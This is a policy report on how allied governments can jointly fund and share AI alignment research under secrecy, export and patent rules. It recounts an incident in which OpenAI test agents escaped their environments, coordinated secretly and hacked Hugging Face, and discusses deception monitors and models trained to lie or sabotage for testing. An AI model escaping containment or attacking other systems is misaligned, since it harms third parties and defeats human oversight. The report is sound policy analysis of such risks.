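# Joint alignment research between allied governments under secrecy, ownership and export rules

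## What joint alignment research is and where it stands

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to detect when they do not. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that build the largest models, while others work in universities and a handful of government institutes. Joint alignment research is alignment research that two or more governments plan, pay for or carry out together. Allied governments have done a little of it since about 2024, and have run into the rules they apply to any sensitive technology about who owns the findings, who may see secret material, what may cross a border, and what researchers may publish.

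An incident in July 2026 shows the kind of failure the field studies. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing a large group of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A United Nations scientific panel described the incident that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

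Part of this is an ordinary security problem. The test environment failed to contain the agents, and engineers can build a more secure one. The alignment problem is that the agents attacked another company, presumably without anyone at OpenAI wanting them to. Better containment would not answer the questions an alignment researcher would like to resolve, such as which part of the training produced the behaviour, whether a monitor reading the agents' messages could have caught it early, and whether a correction that works in the laboratory still works when the agents face a new task.

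Much of the work governments call "AI security" or "evaluation" is only partly alignment research. Testing whether a model deceives its users is alignment research, but testing whether it can help a novice make a pathogen measures a capability, which even a perfectly obedient model might have. Official texts rarely separate the two, so it is hard to tell how much of an agreement concerns alignment.

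### Four things that governments call cooperation

Governments use the word "cooperation" for at least four activities. In a shared declaration, they state common aims, which each then pursues alone or not at all. In an information exchange, their officials and researchers share methods, test results or incident reports. In joint testing, staff from two or more institutes examine the same model under a common plan. In joint funding, governments pool money for one research programme or each pay for part of it.

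*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) makes a simpler distinction between coordination and collaboration, and uses "cooperation" for both. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals "independently and in parallel". They collaborate when they pursue shared goals jointly. The paper's example of coordination is the statement that ministers from 27 nations and the European Union signed in Seoul, which reaffirmed a shared intent but involved no joint effort to act on it. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the British and American government institutes. The British institute is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one has changed its name twice, so this report calls it "the US centre".

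Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars do not agree on these terms, and they wrote about rivals, chiefly the United States and China. But the distinction does not depend on rivalry, and it makes three of the four activities easy to classify. A declaration is coordination, while joint testing and joint funding are collaboration. Information exchange is harder to classify. Two institutes that send each other finished reports are still working in parallel, while two that compare raw results every week to settle on a common method have begun to collaborate. It therefore helps to check whether an agreement to exchange information requires the parties to do anything together once the information arrives.

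The legal difficulties increase in the same order. A declaration creates nothing that anyone could own, classify or export. Exchanging information brings in secrecy and export rules, at least when the information is sensitive. Joint funding also raises the question of who owns the new findings, which the researchers will usually want to publish.

### Four limits on joint work

Ownership rules determine who may use, license or sell a project's inputs and results. Lawyers distinguish background IP, the knowledge and rights a partner owned before the project began, from foreground IP, the knowledge and rights the project produces.

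Governments classify material whose release could harm national security. They show it only to people with a security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may receive secret material up to a stated level. Allies often also apply originator control, which means that a government that receives secret material may pass it on only with the consent of the government that produced it.

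Export control laws require a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". However, the fundamental research exclusion exempts most research that scientists intend to publish openly from these controls.

The last limit is on publication. A funder or partner may have a right of pre-publication review, which lets it read a paper before release and ask for delay or changes.

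### The agreements of autumn 2026

Governments produced several texts on AI safety in the last months of 2026, most of them at the lighter end of the scale. The broadest is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed on 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened. (Frontier models are the most capable at any given time.) The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

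This is pure coordination, since the leaders promised no joint work and no money. Canada, Australia, Germany and Singapore were among the first to sign. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were not, though the text stayed open for others to endorse. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the week's appeals but thought them too weak. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI developers, make them liable for harm and halt work on systems that improve themselves. A country could meet all of these regulatory demands without doing any research with an ally.

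The UK and Canada came closer to practical work on 13 October, when they renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of action. First, the two governments will develop interoperable standards, so that each can recognise security practices the other accepts, and will choose priorities for common international standards. Second, they will share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Third, AISI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ("the Canadian institute") will cooperate on technical work.

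In that third area, the governments are "establishing" regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, but only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so joint testing is a possibility rather than a firm plan. They announced no budget. The announcement does not use the word "alignment", although exchanges on emerging risks and evaluation methods could easily cover the topic.

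Using Five Eyes channels is sensible because the partners already have secure systems there and are used to trusting each other. But those channels exist for cleared officials, so a university researcher in Toronto who studies deceptive models would probably never see a report shared through them. France and Japan also have their own institutes but are not in the partnership.

Both countries also signed the Paris declaration on 9 November, along with France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies signed too, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google and Meta. The text, published in full in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more specific than the September appeal and comes closer to addressing alignment. The signatories promise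 a common framework for evaluating models, which is to cover "model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

Two of the Paris promises bear directly on joint research. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and results. If they carry this out, a researcher in one country could compare results from another without asking anyone's permission. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", so each government can presumably decide for itself what to withhold. Their commitment on incidents is looser, since they only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious ones and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism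 would help". They set aside no money for any of these commitments.

The British government wants to go further in 2027, when it chairs the G20, the group of major economies. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the aim of a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four guardrails. The first, that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong", very nearly defines alignment research and states its purpose more plainly than any other text of the autumn. Under the other three, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

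Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and said that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The offer could matter more to joint research than the compact does, because a government can accept it without waiting for twenty others to agree. The compact is still a plan, though Britain is putting it ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its prospects depend on governments that have so far been reluctant to get involved. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part.

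### The network of institutes and the American position

One standing body brings the United States and its allies together on technical questions. The US centre founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the UK became the network's coordinator at the same time.

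The new name describes the work fairly well. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had left open. Members met again in Seoul in July, around the time they completed their first full guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable across evaluators, get the best performance from a model, keep logs and find errors. Agents are next on the network's agenda.

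This work is useful for alignment research, but only as groundwork. If two institutes draw out a model's abilities in different ways, they cannot tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or the method. The members have already run into the problem of secrecy here. In a companion piece that AISI describes, the Canadian institute argued for being as transparent as possible about aims and methods while withholding details such as data on chemical and biological hazards or the tricks that break a model's safeguards.

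AISI still counted the United States among the ten members in July. The American reasons for belonging are national ones. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre takes part in order to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the centre's parent body.)

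The centre has since stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Members of Congress started to ask why in August. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared this would politicise the findings, while others hoped it might bring influence and money. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For allies, the loss of publications is probably the most serious of these changes. The United States remains a member of the network, but its partners can learn less from it openly than they could a year earlier.

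In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any move towards what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. At home the administration prefers to work through AI companies. It has made an accord with six developers and may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

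The United States still cooperates with other countries on AI. Trump and Kratsios objected to international control, which a joint research programme need not involve. In the same weeks, the United States reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. It also joined 16 other countries in endorsing the Kyoto Vision, an initiative to use AI to speed up science, widen researchers' access to computing and try new ways to fund research (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In November it joined eight partners in the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns protecting AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). The administration evidently will work with allies where it sees a national advantage, but it is less clear whether it sees one in alignment research.

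Under most of these agreements, governments exchange information or promise to, and few of the agreements include funding. The sums governments have announced are for their own national programmes. The latest British budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Kyoto Vision mentions funding, but for science done with AI, not for alignment research. The clearest exception is the Alignment Project, an international fund that pays researchers to work on alignment. AISI leads it and the Canadian institute supports it.

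## Why allies would share alignment findings, and which findings are sensitive

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By the time AISI announced the first 60 grants, the fund had gained new partners and grown to £27 million. The British government's reason for the fund has little to do with Britain in particular. Its notice to applicants, *The Alignment Project*, warns that without advances in alignment research, people may be unable to fully understand or control future systems, with "profound implications for global safety and security".

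If the whole world benefits, a British taxpayer might ask why Britain should pay. The usual answer is that several governments should pay together, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. A finding that makes AI systems safer helps every country where people use them.
2. A government that pays alone counts only the benefit to its own country, so governments that act separately spend too little.
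3. A government loses nothing by sharing a finding.

Economists would call such a finding a public good, because one country's use of it leaves no less for the others, and once researchers publish it, nobody can easily stop a country from using it.

The claim that safer AI helps everyone is mostly right, because people in all the allied countries use the same few models. A developer that corrects dangerous behavior in one of these models protects users in Canada and Britain at the same time. But developers have to adopt a method before it protects anyone, so if Britain pays for one that no large AI company uses, even British users don't benefit.

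### What governments would spend separately and together

Suppose a project costs £30 million and is worth £14 million to each of three governments, for example because it has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result that each values at £140 million. A government that paid for it alone would lose £16 million. Two governments splitting the cost equally would each pay £15 million and lose £1 million. If all three split it equally, each would pay £10 million and come out £4 million ahead.

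Nobody can free-ride on that project, because it collapses if anyone drops out. If its value rose to £18 million for each government, one government would still lose by paying alone, but two could go ahead at £15 million each and gain £3 million apiece. The third would then gain £18 million without paying, compared with £8 million if it paid its share. Each government therefore has a reason to wait and hope that the other two proceed. If all three wait, the project never starts, so the more valuable project may be harder to organise.

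Governments can fund more or less of most research. Suppose three governments each get a benefit of 10 ln *x* million pounds, where *x* is their total spending in millions of pounds, so that every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. An extra pound then brings each government 10/*x* pounds of benefit. A government that considers only itself stops when this falls to one pound, at a total of £10 million, and the other two then have no reason of their own to add anything. If the three decide together, they count the benefit to all of them, 30/*x* pounds, and stop at £30 million. Separate decisions therefore produce a third of the spending that a joint decision would, and with ten equal partners they would produce a tenth.

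Allied governments rarely benefit equally from joint research, which makes it hard to divide the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a £30 million project is worth £24 million, £12 million and £6 million to three governments. An equal split would charge the third government £10 million for £6 million of benefit. Shares in proportion to benefit would be about £17 million, £9 million and £4 million, but no government could really say what a theorem about AI training is worth to it. Each still knows its own valuation better than its partners do, and has a reason to name a low figure to reduce its share.

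### Whether the field needs more public money

Some duplication between national programmes is useful, although it counts as waste in the arithmetic. A result is more credible when two teams reach it by different routes. Trying different approaches also raises the chance that at least one works. If three independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. If three teams pursue the same approach and would all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 20%.

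In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI justified its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project partly by the value of ideas that researchers can pursue outside the large AI companies. A joint fund can support a range of approaches, as the project's 60 grants do, but if one panel chooses all the grants, they may reflect the same blind spots. That seems to be a reason to have several panels, which partners can set up without returning to separate budgets.

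A harder objection is that the field may be short of experienced researchers rather than money. In June 2026 researchers from AISI and Timaeus, an alignment research group, founded a nonprofit called Resolution, based mainly in Berkeley, California. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it, and its founders include members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. In their launch post, the founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers to start new teams already limits how quickly funders can spend, and admitted that they might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. The shortage has affected AISI directly, since it lost some of the staff who knew how to run an international alignment fund. When the supply of good researchers is nearly fixed, an extra grant may do little except raise their pay.

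AI agents could ease the shortage. In experiments that Anthropic published this year, agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten types of failure in AI models, including deception. Their best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But people already knew how to measure these failures, and Resolution's founders think AI systems are still worse than the best humans at judging which problems to work on. Even so, if agents take over more of the work, the scarce inputs will be computing power and access to the strongest models.

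Resolution expects companies to demand good security before they grant that access. A company may sometimes be unable to grant it at all, because others have a say in who may use the model. Governments can help in ways that a research charity would find difficult, since they have secure buildings, vetted staff and some standing to negotiate with companies. This makes shared facilities look more useful relative to cash grants, and is part of the appeal of proposals for a "CERN for AI", a laboratory that several governments would pay for and use.

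Private donors can also outspend governments by a wide margin. In July 2026 Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. It took six weeks to go from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

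At recent exchange rates, this one grant is more than four times the £27 million that the whole Alignment Project coalition had raised. The Alignment Project has closed to applications. AISI says on the project's website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Much more private money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic went public in November. Only some of that money would go to alignment, but the objection is still serious. In the example with logarithmic benefits, a private gift of £30 million would leave the three governments with no reason to spend anything.

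Nobody knows how much spending it would take for the real field to reach that point. Resolution's founders planned to seek at least ten times their initial target of $100–150 million if their methods worked, though people raising money are likely to think more of it would be useful. The source of the money is another concern. Coefficient also funds Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies. A crash in AI shares could therefore shrink the companies' own safety teams and the outside groups that check them at the same time. Public budgets also suffer in a slump, but they depend less on one industry. On balance, private money weakens the case for joint government grants to ordinary academic research much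 more than it weakens the case for work that needs secret information or a government's authority.

Some campaigners would rather governments focused on enforcement. Anthony Aguirre, for instance, demands licensing and liability rules, which would force developers to act on what researchers already know. A government that pays for safety methods but lets companies ignore them may gain very little. Announcing grants is also easier than passing a licensing law, so ministers might use grants as an excuse not to legislate.

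Regulators do need research, however. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that each AI company commit to limits on how capable its models may become, and cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure Pachocki had suggested for the limits has several drawbacks. Whether companies or regulators set the limits, somebody has to do the alignment research of defining the milestones and testing whether a company has met them.

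### How a country can lose by sharing

A country that shares a finding can still use it, but it can lose if the recipient uses the finding to compete or to cause harm. Sometimes a government can share the safe part and withhold the rest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case where both sides gained, and explain that early versions of the device were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

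Their paper describes four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety, but these risks do not apply directly to a group of allies.

One risk is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This made models better behaved and also more useful. A country that wants to keep such gains to itself loses by sharing them. They add that the danger might be a reason not to pursue some projects at all, even without partners.

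A rival might also gain more than its partner from the results, or from the knowledge and computing power it receives for the project. Even testing methods can have this effect. Evaluators often try to get the best possible performance from a model to find the limit of its abilities. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", also improved performance on many ordinary tasks, and the makers of some reasoning models now build it in.

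The other two risks have less to do with AI capabilities. Joint work may expose other kinds of secrets. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how badly an AI-assisted attack could damage it. A partner might also use the project to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in shared software or misusing shared computers.

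How much a country gives away by sharing a method depends on how much AI progress comes from methods rather than computing power. Recent evidence suggests that methods matter a great deal. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train a model with a given amount of computing. Governments have much less control over ideas, which a visiting researcher can remember and take home, than over computer chips, which they can count and stop at a port.

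Knowing how to align a model is often close to knowing how to make it more capable. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour they want. Kaplan explains that they use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. This stage can change a model's abilities considerably. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining scores but reached 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's internal capability index. (Anthropic did not test all its models under identical conditions, so small differences may not mean much.) A paper on training honest models with reinforcement learning may therefore contain good advice on how to make reinforcement learning work in general.

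AI companies treat such knowledge as valuable. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that publishing the company's figures on training compute would hurt it competitively, though he thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. The company has been stricter about other information. This autumn it let METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

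### What changes when the partners are allies

Working with an ally does little to reduce the danger that research will make AI more capable everywhere. The danger comes from the findings themselves, which rivals can also read once the partners publish them.

Defence ministries worry much less about a partner's relative gain when that partner is an ally. Britain, for example, has no military reason to worry if Canada's models improve faster than its own. But companies still compete across allied borders, and an American company is harmed when it loses customers to a French competitor. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions refers to other developers in general. Relative gain among allies is therefore largely a commercial problem, and companies may insist on restrictions that their governments would happily have dropped.

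Secrets are easier to share with allies because channels for sharing them already exist. The remaining danger is that a partner will lose the material by accident, and this risk grows with the number of partners. If each country has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6% for three countries and 18% for ten. A government that trusts the intentions of all nine of its partners may therefore still show a particular file to only two of them.

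A spy or a disgruntled employee in an allied laboratory might plant a backdoor in shared software, even though the allied government itself is unlikely to. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them. That should work just as well among allies, and nobody would have to guess which partner has the weakest security.

These differences also affect which work is suitable to share. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. Allies can do more together on evaluations. The British and American institutes have already tested models together, and governments that exchange intelligence about biological weapons are better placed than rivals to build a joint test for biological hazards.

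### Five cases

A theorem about training is usually the easiest thing to share. Resolution, for example, hopes to prove that certain training methods will make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training time and data. A proof like this contains no secrets, and mathematicians will probably find any mistakes sooner if more of them read it, so governments should let the researchers publish. By default, Resolution publishes openly and quickly after checking for harmful uses. The check is worth keeping even for mathematics, because a theorem that explains how models learn might also show how to train them more cheaply.

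Deciding whether to share an interpretability tool is harder when the tool also improves performance. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. For example, a tool that reveals which training examples taught a model to deceive people might also reveal which examples taught it nothing, and a developer could save money by removing those.

Whether to publish a safety tool that also makes training cheaper should depend on the size of the saving. Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level halves every year. A tool that cuts the cost by 5% would then move a competitor forward by about 27 days, while one that cuts it by half would move the competitor forward by a year. The partners could reasonably publish the first and keep the second among themselves while they look for a version that detects deception without reducing the cost of training. However,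 the saving may be the reason developers adopt the tool. They are much less likely to use a safety tool that makes models worse, although such a tool is easier to share.

The partners can share some parts of a biological-hazard test built on secret knowledge and withhold others. A joint alignment programme might well use such a test to check whether a model hides what it can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one general design, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. Publishing that description does no harm, but the details of which steps matter and what counts as success are sensitive because they could instruct an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise test could guide someone trying to build a model with the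 dangerous ability.

The country that wrote the test could keep the contents at home, run the test on a partner's model and send back the result. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest evaluators can build secure environments that keep test data private. If the partners have to examine the questions, only people with the right clearance should do so. Scores can be sensitive too, because a public table of results could show an attacker which model to target.

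A flaw in a deployed model's safeguards is sensitive for a limited time if the developer can fix it. Suppose researchers in one country find a way to make a popular model ignore its safety training. They should tell the developer at once, and then the allied institutes whose governments use the model. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, the researchers can publish their findings so that other developers can check for it. People in every allied country remain exposed while officials discuss who may know about the flaw.

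Some flaws cannot be fixed quickly. A flaw may affect many companies' models, or it may be in a publicly downloadable model whose copies the developer cannot recall. In such cases, the partners would do better to publish a general warning and withhold the method for exploiting the flaw. They should also agree beforehand that none of them will keep a flaw secret to exploit it. An intelligence agency might be tempted to do that, and an ally who found out would be slow to report the next flaw.

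The weights of a model made to misbehave can be the most dangerous of the five to share. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. To test whether their methods detect lying or sabotage, researchers sometimes train a model to do these things. When the model is small and the misbehavior is trivial, they can publish the weights, and other teams will learn more from the model itself than from a description.

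A powerful model that has learned to sabotage software is riskier to share, because its weights contain all of its abilities as well as the bad behaviour, and nobody can take them back once somebody has copied them. A partner that ran the model carelessly could also suffer an escape like OpenAI's in July. It would usually be safer to keep the weights on one well-protected system and let allied researchers run approved experiments there. The partners could also recreate the behaviour in a weaker model and share that, though the results may not hold for a strong one. The strongest models mostly come from private companies, so even if both governments judged it safe to share an altered version, they might still need permission from the company that built the original.

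## Who owns the findings

A company can refuse to let governments share an altered copy of its model because it owned the model before the joint work began. In contract terms, the model is background IP, while the alteration and anything researchers learn from it are foreground IP. The two can be hard to separate. If a university trains a company's model to lie and then builds a lie detector, the detector is probably foreground IP, but the altered weights combine both kinds, and nobody can run the university's part without the company's.

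Partners with valuable background worry that a joint project will force them to license it. In the US, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 offers some protection. It governs inventions that universities, other nonprofits and small firms make with federal money. Under the section after the act's *Definitions*, an agency cannot make these organizations license their earlier inventions to third parties unless its head has approved a clause allowing this and justified it in writing. Before using the clause, the agency must also offer a hearing and find that others need the earlier invention to put the project's results to use.

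Owning a finding is different from having the right to use it. An owner can sell the finding, license it and sue people who copy it, while a licensee can only use it on agreed terms. Allied buyers of the American F-35 fighter, for example, own their aircraft but have had to argue for access to the software. A government that wants safer AI mostly needs the right to use a finding and to let developers use it, so it can often let someone else own it.

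Under secrecy rules, a university could own a share of a result that its staff are not allowed to read. *Annex 5 Specific rules* (2022), part of the EU's standard research grant agreement, forbids disclosing EU classified information without prior approval, even to other participants in the same project.

### What anyone can own

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of the application. A new way of monitoring a model might qualify, although patent offices are wary of software and often reject applications that amount to an abstract idea. Publishing too early can also rule out a patent. US law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but in most of Europe they usually have to apply before publishing. Alignment researchers often post papers quickly, so many of them have probably given up European patents without thinking about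 it.

Copyright covers code, papers and the written questions in a test. It arises automatically but protects only the way someone has expressed an idea, so a competitor can read a paper and write its own code for the same method. Individual measurements are facts, which nobody owns, though a dataset may have some protection as a collection. Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, and companies rely mainly on secrecy and contracts to protect them.

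A trade secret is valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It can include training recipes and records of failed experiments, which would save a competitor time. Protection lasts until the secret becomes public, and it does not stop anyone from discovering the same thing independently.

Nobody can own a theorem. If Resolution proves that its training methods make unsafe behaviour rare, it will have copyright in the text of the proof, but any developer in any country may use the result. Resolution could prevent this only by keeping the theorem secret.

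One alignment project might produce a theorem, code, a dataset, a patentable method and much unwritten know-how. A contract that covers only "inventions" would leave out most of this. The Bayh-Dole Act has that gap, since it covers only inventions that are or may be patentable (and new plant varieties).

### A patent with three owners

Suppose an American university, a British university and a Japanese electronics company together invent a monitor that halts a model when it starts to deceive its user. A patent applies only in the country that grants it, so the partners obtain one in each of their countries and own all three jointly. Their contract covers tasks and budgets but not ownership. An AI developer then asks to use the monitor in its data centres in all three countries.

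The developer needs a licence from only one of the partners to use the American patent. The U.S. Code's *Joint owners* section lets each owner make, use or sell the invention without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds, unless they have agreed otherwise. American courts have read this to let each owner grant non-exclusive licences too. The American university can therefore license the patent to the developer on its own and keep the whole fee.

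British law gives each owner the same freedom to use the invention, but none may license it or sell a share without the others' consent. *Section 36*, the British patent office's commentary on that part of the Patents Act 1977, adds that the owners have equal shares by default, however much each contributed. An owner can use the invention through an agent or contractor, so the British university could probably hire a firm to run the monitor in the university's experiments, but a court might well treat the arrangement as a licence if the firm used the monitor for its own business.

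Japan's rule is close to the British one. Article 73 of the *Patent Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1959) lets each co-owner use the invention but requires all co-owners to consent to a licence or transfer.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the invention oneself | No consent needed | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Licensing it to a developer | No consent needed for a non-exclusive licence | All owners must consent | All owners must consent |
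| Selling one's share | No consent needed | All owners must consent | All owners must consent |
| If one owner refuses a licence | Another owner can grant it | The patent office can order a licence if there is a deadlock | Officials can award a licence in limited cases |

Suppose the Japanese company refuses because it competes with the developer. The monitor can then run in the American data centre but not in the British or Japanese ones. The company loses little by refusing, since it can keep using the monitor without paying anyone, and the two universities have no contract they could enforce against it.

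They can ask officials for help, but neither country makes this quick. In *Hughes v Paxman*, the Court of Appeal held in 2006 that the head of the British patent office could order a licence when joint owners are deadlocked. The office then decided that the owners in that case were not deadlocked and ordered no licence. In Japan, someone who wants to use a patent can seek a compulsory licence if nobody has made sufficient use of the invention for three years, but that fails if the Japanese company is using the monitor itself. The other route is to persuade the economy minister that a licence is "particularly necessary to the public interest". A deception monitor might meet that test, though a minister may hesitate to overrule a Japanese company for a foreign competitor.

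The more owners a finding has, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse a licence. If each owner has a 90% chance of agreeing to a licence, and their decisions are independent, an owner with two partners gets consent from both 81% of the time, and an owner with five partners gets consent from all five 59% of the time.

In 2022, the Japanese government planned to let universities license jointly owned patents without the co-owner's consent if the invention had gone unused for a certain period without good reason. Kluwer Patent Blog's *The Government of Japan announces the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2022* (2022) warned that companies might rethink which university research they fund, because a university could then license the patent to a competitor. This would be a reasonable worry in alignment too, where the developers who most need a method are often rivals.

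Partners can avoid all this with a paragraph in the contract. The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for addressing intellectual property challenges* (2025) calls for a joint ownership agreement whenever partners cannot separate their contributions. A sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Joint Ownership Clause in Contracts* lets each owner grant non-exclusive licences after giving the others 45 days' notice and paying them fair compensation. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, applies much the same rule by default. The Japanese company would then be entitled to notice and compensation but could not veto the licence. The partners could still disagree about what compensation is fair, so they might do better to agree in advance that licences for safety uses are free.

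### What funders' contracts provide

Many public funders let the institution that makes a finding own it but keep some rights for themselves. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a university must tell the agency about an invention and then has up to two years to decide whether to keep it. If the university keeps it, the government gets a free, permanent licence to use the invention anywhere in the world. Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section, the agency can also require the university to license the invention to others on reasonable terms, although no agency used that power in the act's first four decades.

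The American government's licence is of limited use to allies because it covers only use "for or on behalf of the United States" and the government cannot transfer it. If the US centre paid for a monitor, it could use the monitor in its own tests but could not pass that right to AISI. The act does let an agency reserve additional rights, including rights in foreign patents, when it needs them to meet an international agreement. The agency has to write these rights into the funding agreement, so allies should settle them before the first grant goes out. A British university with American funding should also read its contract closely, because the agency may deny the usual right of ownership to an institution with no place of business in the United States.

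Horizon Europe also gives ownership to the participant that produced the result. The other participants get free access to the results and background they need for their part of the project, and access on fair terms if they need it to exploit their own results. EU institutions may use the results for policy work but not commercially. The *Horizon Europe Open Science Guide* adds that participants must publish their papers openly and make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The access rights are probably the most valuable part for an alignment project, because partners can do little with a method if they cannot get the code it runs on.

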